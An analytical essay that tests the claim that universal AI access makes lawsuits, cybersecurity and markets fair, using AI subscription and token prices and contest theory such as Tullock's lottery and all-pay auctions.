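# Adversarial contests when everyone has AI but some pay for much more

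## The claim that giving everyone AI makes contests fair

In a contest, each side spends money, time or effort to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of one, and does not get that spending back. Examples include a lawsuit, a hacker's attempt to break into a company's network, and two firms' competition for the same customer. Much of this spending goes on skilled mental work, and artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing part of that work. Who has AI, and how much of it, may therefore change who wins.

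In *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence, his word for AI that exceeds human ability, will be a change for the better if everyone has it. He says no single AI could be benevolent to everybody because people want conflicting things, so safety has to come from a balance of power in which many people with strong AI keep one another in check.

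Zuckerberg uses three thought experiments, each comparing a world where only one person or business has superintelligence with a world where everyone does. In the first, he writes that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage over any opponent, "even if they were wrong on the merits". (The merits are the strength of a party's case in fact and law, apart from how well anyone argues it.) If everyone had such a lawyer, he expects justice to be fairer and more efficient than it is now, when litigants are often unequal in skill and resources. In the second, the sole owner of a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, the AI would harden and update every system, making them all safer than they are today. In the third, a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if everyone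 had it, people could create new things and prosperity would spread more widely.

Zuckerberg also says Meta will offer free versions of its AI to billions of people. Those who want more compute, the computing power that runs AI models, will pay for it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says this will keep prices as low as possible and steer capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", but he does not give the auction's rules.

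In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Companies measure and price AI use in tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. The free tier allows up to 100 million tokens a week, according to Zuckerberg's launch post, quoted in eesel AI's *Meta Muse pricing*. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, relays a TechCrunch report that the $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week and the $100 plan 3 billion, thirty times the free allowance. Muse also telephones American businesses, but only for subscribers, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*.

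### The missing premise

Written out step by step, the argument that universal access makes contests fair looks like this:

1. Everyone will have access to superintelligence.
2. Access gives everyone roughly equal capacity.
3. When capacity is roughly equal, the merits decide lawsuits, defenders gain on attackers, and prosperity spreads through markets.

Zuckerberg argues for premises 1 and 3. He backs the promise of access with free versions, more data centres and a return to publishing some of Meta's models. He uses the thought experiments to support the good effects of equality, and for security he also cites the record of open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and find its flaws. He never argues for premise 2, but he suggests it with the phrase "everyone has a superintelligent lawyer", which a reader naturally takes to mean that everyone's lawyers are about equally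 good.

Access to AI, meaning the ability to use it at all, is different from capacity, which is how much AI work a person or company can command, and at what quality and speed. Two litigants may have access to the same model, but one may have it read every document in the case twenty times while the other runs out of tokens halfway through.

Two critics made this objection soon after the essay appeared. Jeremy Daly, a consultant who helps companies build AI into their products, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that the essay uses the word "access" for both a free assistant that plans weekend recipes and the compute it takes to litigate a major case. He added that an auction gives compute to whoever pays the going price, so the wealthy will get more of it for as long as it is scarce enough to auction. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, pointed out that all three of the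 essay's thought experiments go from a single owner to universal ownership. They skip the stage in between, where access is broad but unequal, as it already is under Meta's price list.

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt made a related complaint from Southeast Asia in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*. They called access "a material and institutional condition" that depends on electricity, connections, skills and control of the chips. On their account, even premise 1 requires more than a free app.

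Zuckerberg supplies the best evidence against premise 2. Arguing that jobs will survive, he writes that "there will always be a finite amount of compute", so any use of it has a cost. If compute is finite, people who buy more of it have more capacity. He makes a similar point about security, where he expects defenders to have more compute and to use it to get more intelligence out of the same models.

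He makes his strongest claim about AI that improves itself. Such a system, he writes, might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. Power here depends on effective compute, so it would make no difference that everyone else had AI too. The same reasoning seems to apply in court.

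### Contests and shared gains

Whether unequal AI capacity matters depends on what people use it for. In a lawsuit over $10,000, the claimant wins only what the defendant loses, and both pay to fight the case. If your opponent's AI improves while yours stays the same, you are worse off.

Most of the uses that Zuckerberg describes elsewhere in the essay are not contests, such as recipes for baking with his daughter, a patient tutor, and help with inventing drugs. A pupil who learns algebra from a free tutor loses nothing when the neighbours pay for a better one, unless the two children later compete for the same university place.

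The thought experiments mix the two kinds of activity. The lawyer example is close to a pure contest, although the public also gains when courts get the facts right. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders are rivals, but defenders need not be rivals of each other, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Markets contain both kinds of activity. A firm adds to the total available to share when it invents something useful, but only transfers money when it takes a competitor's customers. Zuckerberg bases his optimism about markets on invention and his warning about the lone business with superintelligence on rivalry.

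The argument needs premise 2 in contests, because there the value of your capacity depends on how much the other side has. It can do without the premise where people can gain without taking from one another, since broad access then does good even if capacity is very unequal.

### Three meanings of a fair outcome

The essay also uses "fair" in three senses. Zuckerberg objects to the lone superintelligent lawyer because its owner could win a bad case, so fairness there means that the deserving side wins. He then blames unfairness in today's courts on unequal skills and resources, which suggests equal chances, meaning that two parties with equally good cases should do equally well whatever each can spend. He concludes that justice would be carried out more fairly and efficiently "than it is today", and he also compares the future with the present when discussing security and markets. By that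 standard, it is enough if everyone ends up better off than now.

Making the chances more equal does not always make the verdict more likely to be correct. Suppose both sides have lawyers so skilled that they can make any evidence look doubtful, and the judge in effect tosses a coin. The chances are equal, but the deserving side loses half the time. Or suppose the richer party is in the right. Its extra spending makes the chances less equal and the verdict more likely to be correct.

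Equal chances also don't guarantee that anybody is better off. Suppose two people with equally good claims to $10,000 each spend $1,000 on the dispute. Each can expect $4,000, which is half the prize less the cost. If AI leads both to spend $2,000, the chances stay even but each can expect only $3,000. Daly fears something like this in the courts, where machines on both sides would keep producing motions and demands for documents until the result is "automated attrition". But AI might also do the original $1,000 of work for $200, and if both sides did no more than that, each could expect $4,800. Whether people gain depends on whether cheaper work leads them to spend less or to do more.

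Daly concludes that giving both sides AI raises the cost of the fight "without changing who wins it". That is plausible for two large companies with full legal teams, but much less so for a tenant who today faces the landlord's lawyer alone. The conclusion also fits poorly with Daly's point that the wealthy will buy more compute, because the extra compute, if it works, should change who wins.

### The strongest reading of the essay

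Premise 2 is false as stated, but the argument can work without it if the essay makes a more modest claim. Zuckerberg may need to show only that broad but unequal access is better than both concentration and today's inequality.

Even some people who dislike Zuckerberg's essay share his worry about concentrated AI. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agreed that centralised AI is dangerous and complained mainly that Zuckerberg, who did so much to centralise the social internet, is the wrong person to say so. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a hostile column, accuses Zuckerberg of recasting AI safety as a question of who holds AI when the harder question is whether anyone can control it, but grants that concentrated AI power "really is terrifying". In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worries him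 more than any of the specific risks others talk about. A world in which one litigant has thirty times as much AI as the other looks like progress compared with one in which one litigant has a superintelligent lawyer and the other has nothing.

Giving more customers access to AI does not give them control of the supply, however. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute. This may not matter much in a dispute between two of Meta's customers, but it plainly could in a dispute between a customer and Meta.

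A free allowance of AI can narrow today's gap between two sides even when the richer one goes on to buy far more. In an invented example, one party to a lawsuit now has $50,000 of legal work done and the other has $500, a lead of a hundred to one. If each also gets $20,000 of free AI work, the totals become $70,000 and $20,500, and the lead falls to a little over three to one. If the richer party then buys up to thirty times the free amount, the multiple in Muse's top plan, its total rises to $650,000 and its lead to about thirty-two to one, still much less than before. It would need a hundred times the free amount to regain its original lead.

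The calculation favors the essay's argument in two ways. It counts a dollar of AI work as equal to a dollar of a lawyer's time, and it measures the lead as a ratio. Measured as a difference, the lead has grown from $49,500 to $629,500. Whether the ratio or the difference decides who wins depends on how contests work, which the essay does not discuss.

Another defense of the claim is that people may need only enough AI, not equal amounts. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said something close to this when Muse came out, telling Axios that the free tier ought to cover the needs of "the vast majority of users". That is surely right for booking a restaurant, which takes a certain amount of work and is then finished. But a litigant also has to answer whatever the other side produces, so how much AI is enough depends on the opponent. The exception would be if there is a level of effort beyond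 which more AI brings no further advantage because there is nothing left to find or argue.

Money already has limits in court. Manual do Usuário, a technology site, mocked the lawyer example by pointing out that Meta keeps losing American cases with the best human lawyers money can buy. This is weak evidence, since Meta may have had bad cases, but a rich party with a bad case should lose in a court that follows the merits.

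So the essay leaves open whether contests become fairer than they are now, in any of the three senses, when everyone has AI and some pay for far more of it. Its promise of fairness rests on that question. The answer depends on how much extra capacity the money buys, how much a lead in capacity changes the odds, and whether the ceiling exists and is low enough for a free allowance to reach.

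## What paying more for AI buys

A tenant with a free AI account and a landlord willing to spend $20,000 both have access to AI. Premise 2 requires that this access give them roughly equal capacity, which it does only if the landlord's money buys little that the free account lacks.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) divides inequality in the use of AI agents into three dimensions. Availability is whether a person can use at least one agent. Quality is what a single agent can do and how it behaves, including its intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is the number of agents a person or organization can deploy. These dimensions compound, so many good agents are worth far more than one poor one.

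Zuckerberg promises availability, but premise 2 is about quality and quantity. Sharp and colleagues add that even with identical agents, people get different results because some are better at directing the work.

### What the money pays for

Paying more most obviously buys a stronger model. Free users of Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can use the Haiku and Sonnet models but not the stronger Opus and Fable models, according to Anthropic's published plan comparison.

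Money also buys longer reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers can set the effort of GPT-6 Astra, a flagship OpenAI model, at five levels from "low" to "max", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The price per token is the same at every level, but the model may use more tokens at higher levels.

A customer can also pay for many agents working in parallel. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Those agents can divide up a large job, check one another's work or try the same problem in different ways. Buying more tokens can therefore get a larger job done or a small one done more carefully.

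Speed costs extra too. Anthropic's fast mode runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for double the price. OpenAI's developer price list, *Flagship models*, sets the Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. OpenAI also takes 40% off eligible work that can wait up to eight hours. For the same tokens from the same model, Ultrafast therefore costs five times as much as the discounted rate, and will cost ten times as much from March.

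Tools and private data matter as well. Claude's free plan leaves out its coding agent, its research mode and its links to Microsoft's office programs. Sharp and colleagues count access to proprietary databases as part of an agent's quality. A company can connect an agent to years of its own records, which a private person doesn't have.

Some models are sold only to approved customers, regardless of what others would pay. OpenAI supplies GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, only to organizations it has approved. It also requires approval for a version of Astra configured for legal work, which costs no more per token than ordinary Astra. The tenant could afford some use of that version but might not be approved.

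### The price ladder in late 2026

Free ChatGPT accounts run on GPT-5.6 Luna and can send unlimited everyday text messages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* quotes the company's reason for lifting the cap: "Access shapes opportunity". The same update gave paying users a slider that sets how long ChatGPT thinks. Free users still face limits on uploading files and analyzing data, and a litigant with many documents would reach those limits first.

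OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes which subscriptions include Astra, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* gives the prices of the top plans. Anthropic charges $20 a month for Claude Pro, and its *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100 plan with five times Pro's usage. The table compares these plans with those for Meta's Muse.

| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
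| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited everyday text | Sonnet and Haiku, limits unpublished | 100 million tokens a week |
| $20 | GPT-6 Astra for agent and coding work | Opus included; Fable costs extra | 500 million tokens a week |
| $100 | Adds GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | Five times the $20 plan; up to half can go on Fable | 3 billion tokens a week |
| Higher plans | $200 for more use; $500 adds Ultrafast | Ultra: ten times the $20 plan's weekly limit | None |

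A $100 plan offers about five times the usage of a $20 plan for Claude and six times for Muse, roughly in proportion to the price. The increase from a free account is harder to measure. In 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* put Pro at five or more times the free usage per session at peak hours, but Anthropic now describes it only as "more usage". If the old multiple still held, the $100 Max plan would offer about 25 times the free usage.

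The plans do not cap what a rich customer can use. Anthropic lets subscribers buy extra usage at its developer prices and set their spending limit to "unlimited". Those prices are per million tokens, with a higher rate for what the model writes (output) than for what it reads (input). GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 each cost $8 and $40, eighty times as much. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, and customers who buy in volume can negotiate a discount.

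### How far $200 and $20,000 go

The next table shows how many tokens two monthly budgets buy at list prices, assuming three input tokens for every output token and no discounts for rereading the same text.

| Model | $200 buys | $20,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 1 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 million | 5 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 12.5 million | 1.25 billion |
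| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | 4.2 million | 417 million |

Anthropic does not publish the size of its free allowance. The blog post *Claude AI Free Tier Limits 2026* (2026) estimates it at 30 to 100 messages a day when spread out, based on the blogger's own testing and other trackers. If a message and its reply use 2,000 tokens, that is 1.8 million to 6 million tokens a month. A $200 budget buys roughly 8 to 28 times as many Sonnet tokens as the free account gets, and $20,000 buys 800 to 2,800 times as many. Spending the $20,000 on Fable 5.2, a model free users can't use, buys 200 to 700 times as many tokens as the free account gets.

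Meta's free allowance for Muse comes to about 430 million tokens a month, some 35 times what $200 buys from Astra at list price. The allowance is not equivalent to thousands of dollars' worth of Astra, though. Token counts are a fair measure of capacity within one model but a poor one across models, because a token from one model may do much more work than a token from another, and agents can use enormous numbers of tokens rereading the same material.

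A higher price per token doesn't always mean a higher cost per task, even between models from the same company. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, reports a test by Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, so the cost per task was about the same, and Astra scored a couple of points higher. For similar work, anyone who can afford Sol can use Astra for little extra money.

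### How much better the work gets

Extra attempts are the easiest purchase to analyze. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, the tries are independent, and a reliable test can pick out a correct answer. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten tries and over 99.9% for a hundred. If the chance per try is only 0.1%, ten tries succeed about 1% of the time, a hundred about 10%, and a thousand 63%. So for any one problem, spending more greatly improves the chance of success only within a certain range of budgets.

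Across many problems, these ranges add up to a smoother curve. For example, a benchmark might have sixty problems: ten that the model solves about once in ten tries, ten that it solves once in a hundred, and so on down to one in a million. Each tenfold increase in tries, and so in spending, brings about ten more problems within reach and raises the score by about 17 percentage points, whether spending rises from $2 to $20 or from $2,000 to $20,000.

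On this pattern, the gain in quality depends on the ratio between the two budgets. Using thirty times the tokens, the gap between Muse's free and top plans, would add about 25 points, and using a hundred times would add about 33. The 17 points per tenfold increase come from the invented mix of problems, and real tasks could give a steeper or flatter curve. But any mix spread evenly over such a wide range of difficulty gives a fixed gain for each tenfold increase.

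Paying for more attempts adds little once the remaining problems are beyond the model, when all its attempts repeat the same mistake, or when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A programmer can run tests on a hundred versions of a program and keep one that passes. A litigant with a hundred drafts of a brief has no such test, because the judge sees only one and rules afterwards. Another AI can rank the drafts, but its judgment then limits how much the extra drafts help.

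Paying for a stronger model brings uneven gains. Anthropic's announcement page for Fable 5.2 compares it on several benchmarks with Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Opus 58.7%. But Fable led by only 89.3% to 87.2% on one test of operating a computer, and Opus scored slightly higher on one of two measures of office work.

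These figures come from the seller, mostly with each model at its highest effort setting. They don't include cost per task, so Fable may have cost much more or less than double. Still, customers gain little by paying for Fable for ordinary office work or operating a computer, though they may get nearly twice as many successes on hard, open-ended projects. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

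A higher price does not guarantee a better model. In October 2026, Anthropic's list price per token for Fable 5.1 was 2.5 times that of the newer Opus 5.5 ($10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, compared with $4 and $20). Opus 5.5 still beat Fable 5.1 on every benchmark where Anthropic reported both, except for a near-tie on one measure of office work.

### Which gaps close

Much of what people pay extra for today soon becomes cheap. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A little over a year later, the far stronger Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, nearly three quarters less, and is included in the $20 subscription. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, costs a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September. Sharp and colleagues expect falling prices and diminishing returns on many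 tasks to put "good enough" agents within almost everyone's reach.

Nilesh Jasani, who founded the investment firm GenInnov, disagrees. In Asia Times, Jasani calls generative AI "not deflationary but inflationary" and estimates that serious work with coding agents costs $4,000 per developer per month. Jasani gives no source for the estimate, and the price lists contradict the inflation claim if it is about the cost of a given ability. But a customer's bill can rise while prices fall, because people find more for the agents to do. Jasani's other argument is stronger. When chips are scarce, suppliers serve their largest accounts first, so inequality begins with how suppliers allocate capacity rather than what they charge. Anthropic does something milder when it gives Max and Ultra subscribers priority at busy times.

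Free models keep improving but lag behind paid ones. In early December 2026, three months after Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the launch, free ChatGPT accounts still ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of the previous generation. In October 2026, Anthropic's newest small model, Haiku 4.5, was a year old. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best paid models by some months. Sharp and colleagues point out that users must also supply the computing power and expertise to run them.

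That kind of delay matters little for a task whose difficulty doesn't change, such as writing a letter asking for repairs. In a contest, the landlord's model improves too, so a tenant using a free model that lags by a year stays a year behind the landlord.

When prices fall, both sides can buy more tokens, but the ratio between them stays the same. At the old Opus price, $200 bought about 6.7 million tokens and $20,000 bought 667 million. At the new price, the same budgets buy 25 million and 2.5 billion, nearly four times as many for each side, and the richer side still gets a hundred times as many as the other. If each tenfold increase in tokens improves the work by a fixed amount, the gap in quality stays the same until the poorer side has so many tokens that more would barely help. That may already be the case in a dispute over a single unpaid invoice, but probably not in one that depends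 on a million emails.

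## How spending decides a contest

The tenant with $200 and the landlord with $20,000 had fixed budgets. In a real dispute, people choose how much to spend based on what they could win and what they expect the other side to do. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies these choices. In its simplest case, two sides have the same AI, the same prices and the same amount to win, so this is where equal access should be most likely to make a contest fair.

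### Tullock's lottery

Much of the theory goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock's "Efficient Rent Seeking" (1980), which analyzed how much people would spend to win a political favor. Rent seeking is spending money to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly, instead of making something people want to buy. Tullock treated the rivalry as a lottery in which each side buys as many tickets as it likes, nobody gets a refund, and a side holding 60% of the tickets has a 60% chance of the prize. The central point of *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), a set of exercises for readers who found Tullock's arithmetic hard, is that one side's effort changes what the other gets for its own, as when Alan buys more tickets and Bob's become worth less.

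In the general version, side A puts in effort x, side B puts in effort y, and A wins with a chance of

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

In economics, a contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. The exponent r, called the contest's decisiveness, sets how strongly a lead in effort raises that chance. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and at r = 1 the contest is a plain lottery. The function's output can also represent a share of the prize, as when two firms split a market.

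This formula suits AI work in which both sides use the same model, make many independent attempts at the same job, and the best attempt wins. Any attempt is as likely as any other to be the best, so a side that makes 300 of the 400 attempts wins 75% of the time, which is the formula with r = 1. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that economists have derived it for innovation tournaments and patent races. The formula also gives the same answer whether you count effort in hours or minutes. Stergios Skaperdas proved that no other formula does so while meeting a few plausible conditions, such as that more effort always helps. Corchón disputes one of those conditions, but that condition matters only when there are three or more rivals.

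### What two equal sides spend

The stake, V, is the value of winning, and a party's outlay is the money it spends. If both sides have spent the same amount and side A adds 1% more effort, then with r = 1 its chance of winning rises from 50% to 1.01/2.01, or 50.25%, a gain of a quarter of a percentage point. For other values of r the gain is about r/4 of a percentage point, which is worth r/4 of 1% of the stake. The extra effort costs 1% of A's outlay. A does better by adding effort while the gain exceeds the cost and by cutting back when it doesn't, so A stops where its outlay equals rV/4. The same is true of B.

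With a stake of $100,000 and r = 1, each side spends $25,000, has an even chance of winning, and has an expected net gain of $25,000. If B kept spending $25,000, A's expected net gain would fall to $24,444 if A spent $20,000 and to $24,545 if A spent $30,000. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own spending.

Both would be better off if they agreed to spend $10,000 each, because each could then expect $40,000. But A could break the agreement, spend about $21,600, and expect almost $46,800. Without someone to enforce it, the agreement is unlikely to last.

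The next table gives the results for several values of r, again with $100,000 at stake.

| Decisiveness (r) | Chance of a side with twice the effort | Outlay of each equal side | Share of the stake both spend together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | $12,500 | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | $25,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 74% | $37,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | $50,000 | 100% |

The rule of rV/4 holds only up to r = 2, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) explain in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. At r = 3, each side would have to pay $75,000 for an even chance at $100,000, and would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spent nothing, the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first side would then gain by spending again. No pair of fixed outlays is therefore stable, and in equilibrium each side varies its outlay at random. Baye and colleagues proved that the two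 sides together spend no more than the prize on average, which helped them explain an experiment by Millner and Pratt with an $8 prize. At r = 3, participants spent an average of $3.34 each, far below the $6 given by rV/4. At r = 1, where the rule holds, they spent $2.24, close to the predicted $2.

### Cheaper effort for both sides

If AI halves the price of effort for everyone, the calculation above doesn't change, because 1% more effort still costs 1% more money. Each side still spends rV/4. In Corchón's version, each unit of effort costs c and each side's effort is rV/(4c), so each side's outlay is c × rV/(4c) = rV/4.

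If an hour's worth of legal analysis costs $100 and each side spends $25,000, each gets 250 hours of it. If the price falls to $50 and they spend the same amount, each gets 500. The odds are still even, but the judge now has 1,000 hours' worth of argument to deal with, up from 500.

In the earlier example, two people each spent $1,000 on a $10,000 dispute. If AI could do the same work for $200, under Tullock's formula they would not keep the savings. Spending $1,000 each on that stake implies r = 0.4, and they would still spend $1,000 each whatever the price of the work, so they would buy five times as much of it. Daly was therefore right that AI on both sides need not change who wins, but in this model the parties' bills stay the same and the extra cost falls on whoever has to process the work.

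Funding bodies may already be facing this kind of extra work. Valvassori Bolgè (2026) reports in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* that applications for the European Research Council's latest Starting Grants rose 60.4% in a year, and that people have linked the rise to AI. The rise comes from additional applicants, whereas Tullock's formula with a fixed number of rivals predicts more work from each one, but reviewers have more to read in both cases.

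Other models give similar results. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) treats admission to academic careers as a tournament in which every applicant adopts a tool that makes them more productive. Competition cancels the gains, and applicants need stronger evidence of ability just to keep their place.

The result holds only if the price falls by the same proportion for both sides, the stake stays the same, and both sides can afford to spend as much as they want. It also depends on the contest success function.

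### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Tullock's formula approaches this rule as r grows without limit. If two equal sides each bid $40,000 for a $100,000 prize, either could win for certain by bidding a dollar more, so they can't settle on a fixed bid. In equilibrium, each bids a random amount between zero and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. Each side spends $50,000 on average, so together they spend the whole value of the prize on average and neither expects to gain anything. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that equal rivals spend the full prize on average, however many there are.

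Halving the price of effort for both sides has the same result as before. Effort doubles and the average outlay doesn't change.

Economists have used the all-pay auction to model lobbying, research races, political campaigns and competition for promotion. It fits best where a small lead decides the winner, as in a race to file a patent.

Something similar happens when each side can keep trying until it is satisfied. *Search Contests* (2026) models rivals who pay for one random draw after another, with the best result winning a fixed prize. This is a simplified picture of AI laboratories testing model designs or drug companies screening compounds. If rivals can make as many draws as they like and each draw is cheap enough, their total spending equals the prize, whatever the odds of a good draw. In Tullock's lottery, where two rivals decide in advance how many tickets to buy, total spending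 is half the prize. A user who tells an AI agent to keep working until the result looks good enough is therefore in the more expensive kind of contest.

### The difference form

Under Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends a dollar. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that real rivals sometimes leave each other alone, and that one sometimes gives way without losing everything. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts:

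1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is the constant 2.718… and k, like r, measures how much a lead counts. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and k is 0.00004 per dollar. If the other side spends nothing, spending $10,000 raises your chance of winning from 50% to 59.9%. That increase is worth $9,900, less than the $10,000 it costs, so both sides do best to spend nothing. This holds only while k times the stake is no more than 4.

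If AI halves the price of effort, the same advantage costs $5,000 and is worth buying. So in this form, making AI cheaper for both sides can start a fight that high prices had prevented. Corchón criticizes difference forms because their results depend on whether you measure spending in dollars or cents. The price result fails for the same reason, because halving the price has the same effect as doubling k.

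Lower costs can also raise spending in contests where performance depends on both effort and luck. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes a case with many contestants in which cost rises with the square of effort. Here, halving the cost of any given effort doubles what the contestants spend. In such a contest, Daly's fear that AI raises the cost of the fight is justified for the parties too.

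Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts where the loser has somewhere to retreat and the winner gets tired or distracted. Lawsuits and political campaigns can fit either form. A party that files nothing may lose by default, as under Tullock's formula, but a judge who looks into the facts may still give a party that argues badly some chance. Similarly, a company that stops advertising usually keeps some of its customers.

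For AI work, the two forms may be equivalent. In the earlier benchmark example, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the score by 17 points, so a given difference in quality corresponds to a given ratio of tokens. If the chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's formula in quality, it therefore follows Tullock's in tokens. If a 17-point lead makes the odds ten to one, r is 1, and if it makes them about three to one, r is one half. This suggests the ratio of the two budgets matters more than the difference between them, as long as extra tokens keep improving the work at that rate.

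Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2025), in *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests*, raise another objection to the ratio form. Under it, two firms that barely try would still split an entire market, and a firm with no rivals could capture it for almost nothing. They add an imaginary rival, which takes part of the prize when the real ones do little. If that rival's effort is fixed and r = 1, two equal firms spend nothing when effort is too expensive, and each firm's spending rises toward a quarter of the stake as effort gets cheaper. This is more realistic for markets where a firm must serve customers before it earns anything.

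### Contests with a ceiling

Suppose that in the $100,000 dispute with r = 1, analysis beyond 500 hours brings no advantage because nothing worth finding or arguing remains. At $100 an hour each side buys 250 hours, and at $50 it buys 500, spending $25,000 in both cases. At $25 it still buys only 500 hours, so it spends $12,500. Below $50 an hour, further price cuts save both sides money but don't give the judge any more to read.

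Some funding bodies use a lottery to limit how much a better proposal helps an applicant. For certain grants, the British Academy chooses at random among proposals that meet a quality threshold, according to Valvassori Bolgè. Further polishing does not improve a proposal's chances once it meets that threshold.

A funder can move the threshold, though. Valvassori Bolgè shows that a funder who can observe effort and wants as much of it as possible should use a lottery of this kind, with a threshold that costs applicants as much to reach as they can expect to win. If one applicant in five gets $100,000, the threshold should require $20,000 of work. When AI makes the work cheaper, such a funder raises the threshold, and the applicants are no better off. The same would happen if judges came to expect more thorough briefs because everyone has AI.

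### How much of the prize rivals burn

With more rivals, each spends less but together they spend more. Corchón's formula for the total spending of n equal rivals is r(n − 1)V/n. With r = 1, two rivals together spend half the prize and ten spend 90% of it, although each of the ten spends only $9,000 for a $100,000 prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that total spending equals the prize when r = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.5 for three.

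Contestants burn a smaller share of the prize when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the formula for a lottery in which the cost of effort rises as a power of the effort. If doubling your effort costs four times as much, two rivals burn a quarter of the prize, and a very large field burns about half. AI may make contests more wasteful because tokens have a flat price, whereas people get tired and find the tenth hour of work in a day harder than the first. If a flat price replaced a cost that rose with the square of effort, two rivals would burn half the prize instead of a quarter, even if AI gave neither an advantage.

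The money rivals spend on a contest goes to lawyers, consultants and AI companies. The loss to society is the other work those people and computers could have done. If AI companies charge much more than their costs, part of the spending is just a transfer from the rivals to those companies.

### Overspending, uncertain stakes and useful effort

People in experiments spend more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that average effort in 30 lottery contest experiments was 72% above the equilibrium. At that rate, each side in the $100,000 dispute would spend $43,000 for an expected gain of $7,000. One reason is that some people enjoy winning and put in effort even when the prize is worth nothing. Others make mistakes, act on impulse or care more about beating their rival than about their own earnings.

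Experiments support most predictions about the direction of change. Participants put in more effort for bigger prizes and less when luck plays a larger part. The $25,000 forecast is probably too low, but that alone does not refute the result on equal price cuts. If people overspend because they value winning for its own sake, winning is worth more to them than the money, and the price of effort still cancels out. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, find that people who value a prize above its real worth overspend in equilibrium without making a mistake.

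Mistakes are harder to allow for. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) notes that overspending grows with the number of rivals, and that it first rises and then falls as participants' relative budgets increase. If people treat cheap AI as a bigger budget, they could spend more or less. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies players who overestimate how much their effort will affect the outcome. Slight overconfidence raises spending, but strong overconfidence lowers it, and more overconfidence always brings in more contestants.

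The theory also assumes that both sides know what winning is worth, but few litigants do. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* describes an experiment with all-pay contests in which some prizes had an uncertain value common to all the contestants. People often spent more than the prize would be worth on average if they won, so they could expect to lose money. Two sides with the same AI at the same price may also spend different amounts because they estimate the stake differently. A price cut doesn't correct those estimates, but AI that helped both parties judge what a claim was worth might, and it could then save them more money than cheaper drafting would.

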